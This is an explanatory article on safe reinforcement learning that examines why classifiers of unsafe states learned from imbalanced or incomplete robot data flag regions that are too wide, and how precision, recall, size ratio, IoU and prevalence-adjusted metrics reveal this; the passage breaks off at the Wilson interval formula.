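# Learned unsafe regions that are too wide: imbalanced data and the precision and recall of the unsafe class in safe reinforcement learning

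## Learning an unsafe region from an agent's experience

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to do a task while avoiding states where it would do harm. Often nobody can specify exactly which states those are, so engineers train a classifier on recorded experience to identify them. The region it marks as unsafe can be much larger than the region that is actually unsafe, and the agent then avoids states it could have used safely.

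A wheeled robot might have to cross a workshop floor from the door to a charging station while avoiding hazards such as a stairwell and a patch of oil. A hazard is a part of the state space (the set of all situations the robot can be in) where the robot's presence is itself a safety violation. Researchers use simulations of similar scenes. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark suite, models hazards as areas where the agent incurs a cost when it enters. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a standard task of this kind, with eight hazards scattered at random around a scene that the robot must cross to reach a goal.

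At each step the robot observes its state, such as its position and speed, and picks an action, such as a turn of the wheels. It then receives a number, the reward, which is higher when it gets closer to the charging station. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many runs to raise the total reward. The robot has to find a route by trial and error, so it also tries things that go wrong. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out that certain errors are unacceptable in many environments, and they propose constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for dealing with this problem.

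### Reward, cost and limit

The formalism has two layers. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets it out, adds one or more cost signals, each with a limit. With a single cost *c* and limit *d*, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

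$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

If the cost is 1 for each step on a hazard and 0 for every other step, with no discounting, a limit of 0.1 allows the robot an average of one step on a hazard every ten runs. A limit of 0 rules out any step on a hazard.

Subtracting points from the reward for each violation doesn't guarantee safety, though it looks simpler than tracking reward and cost separately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with a penalty of −100 for a collision, an agent may still choose the collision if it expects to gain more than 100 elsewhere, or if its estimate of future reward is poor in that part of the state space. Tracking cost separately prevents the agent from trading a violation for reward.

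The limit in the formula still applies to a total over whole runs. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a limit does not address violations at individual states. The paper belongs to a line of work that sorts states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable set may include states from which the agent can no longer avoid a hazard, as well as the hazards themselves. A robot is in such a state when it is sliding towards the stairwell too fast to brake. The set of all such states is called the backward reachable tube. The method needs an unsafe region whether or not that region includes these states.

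An engineer can sometimes draw the unsafe region on a floor plan, but often this doesn't work. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, observe that writing down a cost function requires anticipating every possible unsafe behaviour, and that the right limit may also be unknown. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, add that some constraints are part of an expert's skill, and the expert cannot put them into words. For example, the technician who drives the robot by hand avoids the wet floor by the sink but has never mapped it. In such cases, engineers fit a learned constraint to data. This is a rule or classifier that marks the states an agent must avoid, and those states make up the flagged region.

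### What each kind of data leaves open

The most direct data are individually labelled states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) uses such labels for simulated navigation robots, with an indicator that is 1 where the robot violates the constraint and 0 elsewhere. To learn where the safe area ends, the method needs runs in which the agent deliberately violates the constraint, as well as runs that reach the goal. The classifier's predictions for the floor between labelled spots are guesses. Low and Kumar also describe expert feedback on single states as prohibitively expensive to collect.

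A program can also derive the labels from recordings, without human judgment. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train a simulated four-legged robot and label a state unsafe if the run ends in failure within a fixed number of further steps. The label therefore depends on what the robot did next, and a fall may mean that the state was unrecoverable or only that the robot handled it badly. Ju and colleagues treat labels based on more distant failures as less reliable, so they reduce the weight of an unsafe label exponentially with the number of steps before the failure.

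Labeling a whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in a run, takes even less effort. Low and Kumar assume that a run is labeled "unsafe" if its total cost exceeded the budget, and that the learner receives neither the costs nor the budget. If a robot took 200 steps and three of them were on the oil, the label would not identify those three. If every unsafe run also went through the same doorway, and no safe run did, the data would not show whether the oil or the doorway was the cause. Low and Kumar's model splits the probability that a run is safe into a product of per-step scores, each between 0 and 1, so a score well below 1 points to the step that made the run unsafe. They also show that in a simpler model that estimates step costs and a budget, adding the same constant to the budget and to the summed cost leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels cannot determine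 how large either one is.

The last kind of data contains no violations, only demonstrations by an expert who kept to the constraint. Learning from such data is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define as inferring the implicit constraints that experts adhere to from their demonstrations. Suppose the technician always takes the left aisle. The right aisle may have a hazard in it, or the technician may like the left one, and we cannot tell which from the paths alone. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general problem that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Methods usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains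 the expert's behaviour. If the right aisle is shorter and the technician wants short routes, then avoiding it is evidence of a hazard.

That evidence is reliable only if the expert was trying to earn reward and was good at it. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) acknowledges that if the demonstrations are not optimal, its method is expected to learn other constraints under which they would have been optimal. For example, if a technician took a longer route to talk to a colleague, the method would wrongly learn that the shorter route is unsafe.

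In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) fit a model of how the robot moves and use it to generate paths near the demonstrated ones that would have earned more reward. They treat these paths as synthetic unsafe data, on the reasoning that the expert would have taken them if they were safe. This seems a sensible use of what the expert declined to do, and it avoids sending a real robot into hazards, but the unsafe examples are inferred rather than observed.

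Another approach scores each state and action by how much it resembles the demonstrations and multiplies the scores along a path. Papadopoulos and Vouros call this very strict, because one unfamiliar step can make a whole path count as unsafe, and the agent may become very conservative. Even if every step scores 0.99, the product for a path of 100 steps is only 0.37.

### Why the data are lopsided

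Unsafe examples are hard to collect because violations do damage, such as breaking a robot that falls down a stairwell. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that rely on data from policies that may violate the constraint. Unsafe events also become rarer as the policy improves, as Ju and colleagues note, so a classifier that keeps learning from fresh runs sees mostly safe states and can forget earlier failures. They keep the old unsafe examples in a separate store for that reason. In *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring*, Ayotunde, Xu and colleagues (2026) train on simulated drone flights cut into short windows, with about 76 safe windows for every unsafe one.

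Unsafe examples are not always scarce. In the offline datasets that Keswani and colleagues use for three simulated tasks, fewer than 3% of the trajectories are free of violations. But a trajectory counts as unsafe if it contains even one violation, so unsafe states could still be a small share of the data.

Safe states pose a different problem, which gets less attention. An agent that has found a good route repeats it, so the data can leave out many safe states. After a few hundred runs, the robot has crossed the middle of the left aisle hundreds of times but may never have been behind the shelves, where the floor is also safe. Coverage is how much of the safe part of the state space the training data include. Where coverage is poor, a harmless corner looks the same in the data as a hazard the expert avoided, because the data contain no visits to either.

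These two shortages tend to have opposite effects on the size of the learned unsafe region. Ayotunde and colleagues state that models trained on very imbalanced data usually over-predict the majority class. For the robot, this means that too many states are marked safe and the unsafe region is too small. The region can become too large when people try to make up for the missing unsafe examples by inferring hazards from empty floor, giving the few known violations much more weight, or labeling too many states unsafe.

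### Counting right and wrong answers

To judge a flagged region one needs test states whose true status is known. Each test state then has one of four outcomes. Take 1,000 states spread evenly over the workshop floor, of which 50 are truly unsafe, and suppose the classifier produces these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
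| Truly safe | 135 (false positives) | 815 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged test states that are truly unsafe (45 of 180, or 25%). Recall is the share of truly unsafe test states that the classifier flags (45 of 50, or 90%). The false-alarm rate is the share of truly safe test states that it flags (135 of 950, or about 14%). Prevalence is the share of test states that are truly unsafe (50 of 1,000, or 5%).

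The prevalence of unsafe states can vary a lot between sets of data. Ayotunde and colleagues split their drone data by time, and the ratio of safe to unsafe windows was 76 to 1 in the training part and 13 to 1 in the test part. About 1.3% of the training windows were therefore unsafe, compared with about 7.1% of the test windows.

Accuracy, the share of all states classified correctly, is nearly useless for judging a classifier of unsafe states. The classifier in the table gets 860 of 1,000 states right, an accuracy of 86%. A classifier that flags nothing scores higher, at 95%, because it gets all 950 safe states right, but its recall is zero and it would let the robot drive down the stairs. On the training part of the drone data, flagging nothing would score 98.7%.

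Anyone comparing papers also has to check which class each one treats as positive. The table treats unsafe as positive, as do Ayotunde and colleagues, but Keswani and colleagues treat safe as positive. Their "false-positive rate" is therefore the share of unsafe steps that their classifier passed as safe. It was between 12.5% and 25.7% on the three tasks where violations occurred, which corresponds to a recall of 74.3% to 87.5% on the unsafe class. Their "false-negative rate" is the table's false-alarm rate, and it ranges from 9.2% to 32.4% over five tasks. The difference in convention is most misleading for precision. On a simulated drone task they report a precision of 94.4%, which is the share of steps passed as safe that were not followed by a violation. Their three rates for that task together imply that about 13.5% of steps were unsafe and that precision on the unsafe class was only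 about 26% for the same classifier on the same steps.

### Too wide, or in the wrong place

There are 50 unsafe states, but the classifier in the table flags 180, so its flagged region is 3.6 times the size it should be. This size ratio equals recall divided by precision, and a region is over-wide when the ratio is clearly above 1. An over-wide region may only make the robot take a longer detour around the oil than it needs to, but it can also make the robot stop moving. Quessy and colleagues saw an agent stop moving when they used a related method, which learns the set of states that the agent may safely explore. With too few demonstrations, their agent often failed to reach the goal, and each failure shrank the set. After 50 updates, the agent expected every move to be unsafe and stayed at the start. This happened because of the failed runs rather than a misjudged hazard. When they deleted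 recent batches of failed runs from the training data, the simplest of their tasks needed 25 demonstrations instead of 125.

A region can also be the right size and still be wrong. Suppose another classifier flags 50 states on the workshop floor, but only 10 of them are among the 50 unsafe ones. Its precision and recall are both 20%. Invented unsafe labels can easily lead to errors of this kind. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) compared several ways of making up such labels from safe demonstrations of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller has to keep upright. One method applied actions to the expert's states and labelled the resulting states unsafe. Where the expert's states were close together, the "unsafe" states were right beside safe ones. Another method labelled only the outer boundary of the demonstrated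 area as unsafe, but its boundary test also picked out safe states near the origin.

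## Deciding what is truly unsafe and which states to test on

The workshop example assumed that somebody knew which 50 of the 1,000 states were truly unsafe, and that states spread evenly over the floor were the right ones to test on. Both assumptions are choices, and changing either one can change the same classifier's precision a lot.

### The hazard, or the states that lead to it

A robot that moves at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a* travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If *v* is 1 m/s and *a* is 2 m/s², it travels 0.25 m. Suppose the robot is heading straight for the stairwell at that speed, 0.2 m from the edge, with no room to steer around it. It will go over the edge whatever it does, so the state belongs to the backward reachable tube, and a classifier that flags it is correct. The same flag counts as a false alarm if only states inside the stairwell's outline are labeled unsafe,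 because the robot isn't on the stairs yet.

Scoring against the hazard instead of the tube can change the results a lot. Say the stairwell takes up the last 0.5 m of a corridor, and the test states are evenly spaced positions of a robot driving towards it at 1 m/s. The robot needs 0.25 m to stop, so the tube, which includes the hazard, covers 0.75 m. A classifier that flags exactly those 0.75 m has perfect precision and recall against the tube, but against the hazard its precision is 67% and its size ratio is 1.5. At 2 m/s the stopping distance is 1 m, so the tube covers 1.5 m, and a classifier that flags exactly the tube has a precision of only 33% against the hazard.

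The right target depends on the classifier's job. If it has to stop a moving robot, it should be judged against the tube, since an alarm at the edge of the hazard comes too late. If it supplies a constraint to a learning algorithm that plans ahead and can account for braking, it can be judged against the hazard alone. When both targets are available, it makes sense to score against both, because flagged states outside the hazard but inside the tube are useful warnings, and only those outside the tube make the unsafe region too wide.

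Papers define the tube differently. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) defines it for one fixed policy, so a robot that always brakes late has a larger tube than its brakes require. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses the term for states from which the system can reach a target set without violating a constraint, so the states in its tube are the safe ones.

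Some labels, like those of Ju and colleagues, mark whether a failure occurs within a fixed number of steps. This sets another target, which changes with the number of steps. They found that 25 steps, or half a second, worked best for their robot in unfamiliar conditions, and that longer horizons could make the safety critic (the learned function that estimates the risk of a future violation) too conservative.

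### A classifier that receives position but not speed

A robot 0.2 m from a stairwell is unsafe if it is driving towards the stairs at 1 m/s, but safe if it is parked. A classifier that receives only the position has to label both states the same. To catch every unsafe state, it has to flag every position within the stopping distance at top speed. For a top speed of 2 m/s, that is a band 1 m wide, although a robot moving at 0.2 m/s needs only 1 cm to stop.

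Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove a general version of this. They divide the classifier's inputs into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. To accept no unsafe action in the data, the filter must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with an unsafe one. In their experiment, a planner steers a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. They set each filter's threshold to let through about 2% of unsafe actions. A classifier given the ball's position and velocity, but nothing about the block, refused 55.6% of safe actions. One given the full state refused 25.9%. Some of those refusals were probably avoidable, since a classifier using camera images and an encoder trained on the safety labels refused only 16.1%.

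Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, ran a similar comparison with a robot arm that heats wax in a pan and must not let it exceed 72°C. A colour camera shows temperature poorly. They trained one model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, and had each predict 16 steps ahead on held-out recordings. The outcome shares they report imply that the colour-only model had a recall of about 82% and a precision of 36% on the unsafe class, while the model with infrared had 80% and 95%. Without infrared, recall hardly changed, but the size ratio rose from about 0.8 to 2.3.

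Missing information can also make a classifier miss unsafe states. When Kim and colleagues controlled the arm with safety filters based on the two models, the colour-only filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while the filter with infrared succeeded every time. The true labels should depend on speed or temperature even if the classifier never receives it, because otherwise the test can't detect false alarms or misses caused by the missing input.

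### What a constraint learned from safe paths recovers

An engineer who has only demonstrations can't fully choose whether to learn the hazard or the tube. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. Avoiding the hazard requires avoiding the tube, because every path from the tube leads to the hazard, and avoiding the tube also avoids the hazard inside it. The two rules therefore have the same best policies, so safe demonstrations can't reveal which one the expert had in mind.

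The next step of the proof compares the expert with a learner that has no constraint yet. Let ρ₀(s) be how often the learner visits state *s*, and ρ_E(s) how often the expert does. The best classifier for telling the learner's states from the expert's assigns the score

$$c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_0(s)}{\rho_E(s)} .$$

The score is infinite wherever the learner goes and the expert never does. If the learner visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube, the score is infinite exactly on the tube. Qadri and colleagues ensure this coverage by assuming that both behave with some randomness, but they acknowledge that the expert's full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations from many tasks help, but safe states that the learner visits and the expert never does still get an infinite score. The proof therefore doesn't show that all the extra width in a real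 flagged region comes from the tube.

Their experiment used a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. An agile version could change its speed and direction more than twice as strongly as a less agile one. They trained on about 200 demonstrations and computed the true tubes numerically on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid over two position coordinates and the heading. The less agile car had the larger tube, and each car's learned region looked similar to its tube. They attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage. This visual comparison is clearer evidence than their precision and recall scores, because the caption gives the obstacle as the reference for the scores, while the text uses them as evidence for a match with the tube.

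For a robot that can stop or turn away instantly, the tube and the hazard are the same, so such a robot helps separate the two sources of extra width. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* includes a simulated robot of this kind. Its learned constraint correctly flagged the circular obstacle, but also flagged areas far from it. Those areas cannot belong to the tube, so they must have been flagged because the demonstrations, which were concentrated around the obstacle, covered them poorly.

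### Moving the constraint to another robot

Because the tube depends on brakes and steering, a constraint learned from one robot may not suit another. Suppose a heavy robot brakes at 1 m/s² and needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s. A lighter robot that can stop in 0.25 m but uses the heavy robot's tube has to brake twice as far from the hazard as necessary. Qadri and colleagues conclude that transferring a constraint from a less agile robot to a more agile one makes the policy too conservative. A constraint learned from a robot that can stop instantly covers only the hazard itself, so another robot can use it if its training accounts for its own braking distance.

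They also expect excess caution when a constraint passes from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one. This doesn't seem to follow if the two differ only in how strongly they can brake and steer. The more agile robot could copy any safe path of the less agile one, so no state on that path lies in the more agile robot's tube. If the constraint takes speed into account, the heavy robot therefore starts braking 0.5 m from the edge, as it would have done anyway. Excess caution does arise if the constraint uses only position. A fixed margin of 0.25 m then effectively widens the stairwell, so the heavy robot has to start braking 0.75 m from the real edge.

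Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning constraints from several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states marked unsafe for every robot. Those states should approximate the hazard.

### Which states to test on

Testing on states drawn uniformly from the state space shows how large the flagged region is compared with the truly unsafe one. The size ratio is then a ratio of volumes, so safe floor behind the shelves counts as much as the aisle that the robot uses every day. The tester also has to set the limits of the space, including the range of speeds. If that range includes speeds the robot can't reach, the score partly reflects situations that never occur.

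Testing the classifier on states that the policy visits shows how often it will raise a false alarm or miss a danger in use. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (*SMARLA*, 2023) tested a safety monitor this way, but on whole runs instead of single states. For an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart, they trained the monitor on 2,200 runs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It identified all 99 unsafe runs and, with its most cautious alarm rule, raised 11 false alarms, for a precision of 90%.

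Such a result holds only for the policy that produced the runs. Testing on these runs can also hide an over-wide region if the policy was trained to obey the learned constraint. Such a policy stays out of the flagged region, so its runs contain few states from there. The classifier may then show hardly any false alarms even if it wrongly flags half the workshop as unsafe.

An enriched sample deliberately includes many states near hazards, which makes it possible to check whether the boundary is in the right place and to get a usable estimate of recall from fewer labels. Mootz and colleagues built an extreme example from 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball and action, but the block was in a different place, so the action was unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. One of their filters classified both scenes the same way in every pair, which showed that it had no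 usable information about the block.

This can save many labels. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that with ordinary random sampling, the variance of a recall estimate is approximately R(1 − R)/(Nε), where R is the recall, N the number of labelled states and ε the prevalence. For a recall of 90%, a standard error of 3 percentage points requires about 2,000 labelled states at a prevalence of 5%, and 10,000 at 1%. Only about 100 of the labelled states are unsafe in either case, and recall depends only on those.

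### Weighting an enriched sample

Raw precision from an enriched sample describes neither the whole floor nor the robot's normal use, because the sample contains too many unsafe states. Weights can correct this. Let p(s) be the probability of drawing state *s* under the distribution of interest, and q(s) its probability under the enriched sampling. For each test state *i*, let uᵢ be 1 if the state is truly unsafe and fᵢ be 1 if the classifier flags it, and 0 otherwise. Then

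$$w_i=\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)},\qquad \text{precision}\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i u_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i f_i},\qquad \text{recall}\approx\frac{\sum_i w_i u_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i u_i}.$$

Suppose a band around the hazards makes up 10% of the workshop's state space and contains all the unsafe states. A tester draws 500 states from the band and 500 from the rest. To recover a uniform distribution, each state in the band gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each state elsewhere gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. With invented counts:

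| | States drawn | Weight | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, not flagged | Safe, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near hazards | 500 | 0.2 | 225 | 25 | 225 |
| Elsewhere | 500 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | | 45 | 5 | 135 |

Raw precision is 225 out of 500, or 45%. Weighted precision is 45 out of 180, or 25%, the same as for the classifier in the original workshop table. Recall is 90% with or without weights, because all the unsafe states have the same weight.

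The same labels can also give an estimate of precision in normal use. If the robot spends only 2% of its time in the band, the weights become 0.04 and 1.96, and precision falls to about 8%, mostly because unsafe states are rarer. This estimate assumes that the robot visits all parts of each zone equally often. A careful robot probably keeps to the outer edge of the band, so a real test would need smaller zones.

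The method works only if q(s) is above zero for every state where p(s) is above zero and either the classifier or the true label marks the state as unsafe. In the table, the 50 false alarms far from any hazard account for 90 of the 135 false alarms after weighting. A tester who sampled only near the hazards would have found a precision of 50% and missed most of the excess region. Taking very few samples from the rest of the floor would also be a problem, because each would have a large weight and a handful could change the result substantially.

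### Getting unsafe test states without accidents

In simulation, a tester can reset the robot to any position and speed and see what happens. Mootz and colleagues simulate an action, then brake the ball, and label the action unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block at any point. This test takes little compute and is repeatable, but steering might have avoided a collision in some states where braking didn't. Labels from a single emergency manoeuvre can therefore make the reference region larger than the true tube, which makes an over-wide classifier look better than it is.

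Testing from random starting states is inefficient when failures are very rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 runs. They trained a failure predictor on data from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. When they used it to choose difficult starting positions, they found a fall in a median of 33 runs. They also weighted the results to correct for this choice of positions, which gave an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The search is efficient only if the earlier versions fail in similar ways to the final one.

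If the hazards are on a floor plan, a tester can label many states without running the robot by comparing the distance to each hazard with the stopping distance. This requires the right braking rate. On a wet floor the robot may slow at only 1 m/s², which makes the tube longer than the one calculated for a dry floor. The tester can check the braking rate in a few trials with the real robot, replacing the stairwell with tape on a flat floor and resetting the robot to a marked starting point each time.

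### Keeping whole trajectories out of training

Test states must come from trajectories that the classifier didn't train on. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and records its state 20 times a second produces states 5 cm apart. If a tester shuffles all the states and sets aside a random fifth for testing, almost every test state has a near-identical neighbour in the training data, often with a label from the same failure. A classifier that has only memorised its training trajectories will then score well.

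Mootz and colleagues assigned each of their 3,000 runs as a whole to training, choosing settings, setting the threshold or testing. They generated the 1,000 runs for the threshold and the final test only after fixing all models and settings. To set the threshold, they used only one unsafe action from each run, because actions from the same run aren't independent. For the same reason, recall measured on 1,000 unsafe states from five crashes should have much wider error bars than recall measured on 1,000 unsafe states from separate crashes.

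Testing on new trajectories doesn't reveal false alarms in safe parts of the floor that no trajectory reaches. If every training and test run goes down the left aisle, a false alarm behind the shelves never lowers the classifier's score. Test states for that area have to come from simulation, the floor plan or a deliberate visit.

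## Reading precision and recall on the unsafe class

To judge the flagged region from its precision and recall, a reader needs to know how the tester chose the states, how rare the unsafe ones are and how many of them the test includes.

### The size ratio

Let TP, FP and FN be the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Dividing recall by precision cancels the true positives:

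$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}=\frac{TP/(TP+FN)}{TP/(TP+FP)}=\frac{TP+FP}{TP+FN}=\frac{\text{flagged}}{\text{truly unsafe}} .$$

The formula is handy for papers that give precision and recall but no counts.

The result is a ratio of areas only when the test states are sampled uniformly. The workshop classifier has a recall of 90%. Its precision is 45% on the raw enriched sample, which gives a size ratio of 2, and about 8% in normal use, which gives about 12. The ratio of 12 is still useful because it means the classifier raises about 12 alarms for every truly unsafe state the robot visits, but the flagged region covers only 3.6 times the floor area of the unsafe states.

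Accuracy and recall can both be high while the learned unsafe region grows. In *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of unsafe positions for a simulated two-joint robot arm and varied the penalty for missing an unsafe position. They list errors, accuracy and recall for each penalty. The last column below is the size ratio calculated from their counts.

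| Cost of a miss | Missed unsafe positions | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 82 | 97.3% | 95.1% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 19 | 157 | 97.0% | 98.8% | 1.09 |
| 6.92 | 0 | 387 | 93.3% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 482 | 91.7% | 100% | 1.31 |

Hu and colleagues chose a cost of 6.92 because raising it to 10 adds 95 false alarms and prevents no misses. They measured all this on the training samples, which included extra points near the boundary, so the ratios describe the fit to those samples and give only a rough estimate of the area.

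### Telling a wide region from a displaced one

The size ratio can't detect a region of the right size in the wrong place, so we also need a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of test states that are both flagged and truly unsafe by the number that are either:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\text{precision}}+\dfrac{1}{\text{recall}}-1} .$$

The second form holds because 1/precision is (TP + FP)/TP and 1/recall is (TP + FN)/TP, so their sum is (2TP + FP + FN)/TP.

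The workshop classifier has an IoU of 45/185, or 0.24. The misplaced classifier from the introduction, which flagged 50 states and got 10 of them right, has an IoU of 10/90, or 0.11. To interpret these values it helps to know the highest IoU that a region of a given size could have. If the size ratio is B and B is at least 1, the best the region can do is cover every unsafe state, which gives an IoU of 1/B. For the workshop classifier that limit is 0.28, and it reaches 0.24, so nearly all of its error is width. The misplaced classifier has the right size, so its limit is 1, and the shortfall is entirely displacement. (If B is below 1, the limit is B.)

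Choosing a classifier by IoU alone can produce an unsafe region that is too wide. Baldwin and Kain (2006), in *Sensitivity of Several Performance Measures to Displacement Error, Bias, and Event Frequency*, studied this problem for forecasts of where heavy rain will fall. They drew the forecast and observed areas as two circles and varied the distance between the centres and the ratio of the circles' sizes, which they call "bias". Whenever the centres are apart, the forecast circle with the highest IoU, which they call "threat score", is larger than the observed one, and the best size grows with the distance.

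Suppose an oil patch has a radius of 1 m and the classifier flags a disc centred 1 m from the patch's centre. If the disc also has a radius of 1 m, its precision and recall are both 39% and its IoU is 0.24. With a radius of 1.5 m, recall rises to 74%, precision drops to 33% and IoU increases to 0.30. An engineer who tunes for IoU would pick the larger disc, which has 2.25 times the area of the patch. Baldwin and Kain also analysed a threat score adjusted for size, but it reaches its maximum whenever the forecast covers the whole observed area, so a classifier that flagged the entire workshop would get a perfect score.

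The larger disc may still be the better choice for the robot, because a size ratio above 1 is a fault only if it does more harm than it prevents. Baldwin and Kain cite a study of a city that had to decide when to treat slippery roads. Forecasts with a size ratio of 1.8 were worth more money to the city than forecasts with a ratio of 1, although the latter scored better on the accuracy measures.

Forecasters put all four quantities on one plot, which CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, calls a performance diagram. Precision is on the horizontal axis, recall is on the vertical axis and a perfect forecast is in the upper right corner. Lines of equal size ratio radiate from the origin, as METviewer's guide *Performance Diagrams* explains, and each line's slope equals its ratio. The workshop classifier lies on a steep line near the left edge, while the misplaced one lies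 on the diagonal, close to the origin.

### Precision falls as unsafe states become rarer

Precision also depends on prevalence. Let R be recall, F the false-alarm rate, p the prevalence and N the number of test states. There are Np unsafe states, and the classifier flags RNp of them. It also flags FN(1 − p) of the N(1 − p) safe states. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

$$\text{precision}=\frac{Rp}{Rp+F(1-p)},\qquad \text{size ratio}=R+F\,\frac{1-p}{p} .$$

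A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% then gives these results:

| Prevalence | Share of all states flagged | Precision | Size ratio | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.67 | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.15 | 5.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.018 | 51 | 0.018 |

The classifier is equally good at separating safe from unsafe states in all three rows, so a fall in precision from one environment to the next is not by itself evidence of worse learning. The false-alarm rate measures how much of the safe floor the robot loses, while the size ratio compares the size of the flagged region with that of the unsafe region. Even with a size ratio of 51, the robot can still use 95% of the safe floor, as in the other two rows. To reach a precision of 50% at a prevalence of 0.1%, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

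The table keeps the false-alarm rate constant as prevalence falls, but in practice the rate may change. Suppose the workshop owner adds a second hall of the same size with no hazards, and the classifier flags nothing there. Prevalence halves to 2.5%, the false-alarm rate falls from 14.2% to 6.9%, and precision stays at 25%. Baldwin and Kain found the same with their circles, where event frequency had no effect on the threat score. They mention an earlier analysis that held recall and the false-alarm rate constant and found the score highly sensitive to frequency. Both results are correct, so anyone who sees precision fall should check recall and the false-alarm rate before attributing the drop to the classifier or to prevalence.

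To compare environments fairly, we can calculate precision as if they all had the same prevalence. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by rescaling the false positives. If the test set has prevalence p and the chosen reference prevalence is p₀, then

$$\text{precision at } p_0=\frac{TP}{TP+\dfrac{p(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p)}\,FP} .$$

This is the same as putting R, F and p₀ into the earlier formula. For example, a classifier might have 90% recall in two workshops. In the old one, prevalence is 10%, the false-alarm rate is 5% and precision is 67%. In the new one, prevalence is 1%, the false-alarm rate is 2% and precision is 31%. At a common prevalence of 10%, precision in the new workshop would be 83%, so the classifier works better there despite its lower raw precision.

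The correction can also make a good result look weaker. On the drone data, Ayotunde and colleagues' method has a mean precision of 79% and a mean recall of 81%, so it flags about as many windows as are actually unsafe. The test part has 13 safe windows for each unsafe one, while the training part has 76. At the training part's ratio, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 39%, and the method would flag about twice as many windows as are actually unsafe.

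The reference prevalence should be close to the prevalence the robot will encounter. Siblini and colleagues compared rankings of 30 models on each of several hundred datasets. On the four datasets where the rare class made up less than 1%, rankings at a reference prevalence of 50% often disagreed with rankings by the ordinary precision-based scores. Reaching the chosen prevalence doesn't require discarding test states. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, warn that discarding them can cause significant errors. Siblini and colleagues explain that a random selection may drop more of the difficult cases than the easy ones, or the reverse.

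### Recall measured on a few unsafe states

Changing the prevalence doesn't change recall if the kinds of unsafe state stay the same, but recall often rests on very few states. Suppose a test includes 30 independent unsafe states and the classifier flags 27 of them. Recall is 90%, but another 30 states could easily have given 80% or 97%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed share $\hat r$ of n states, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

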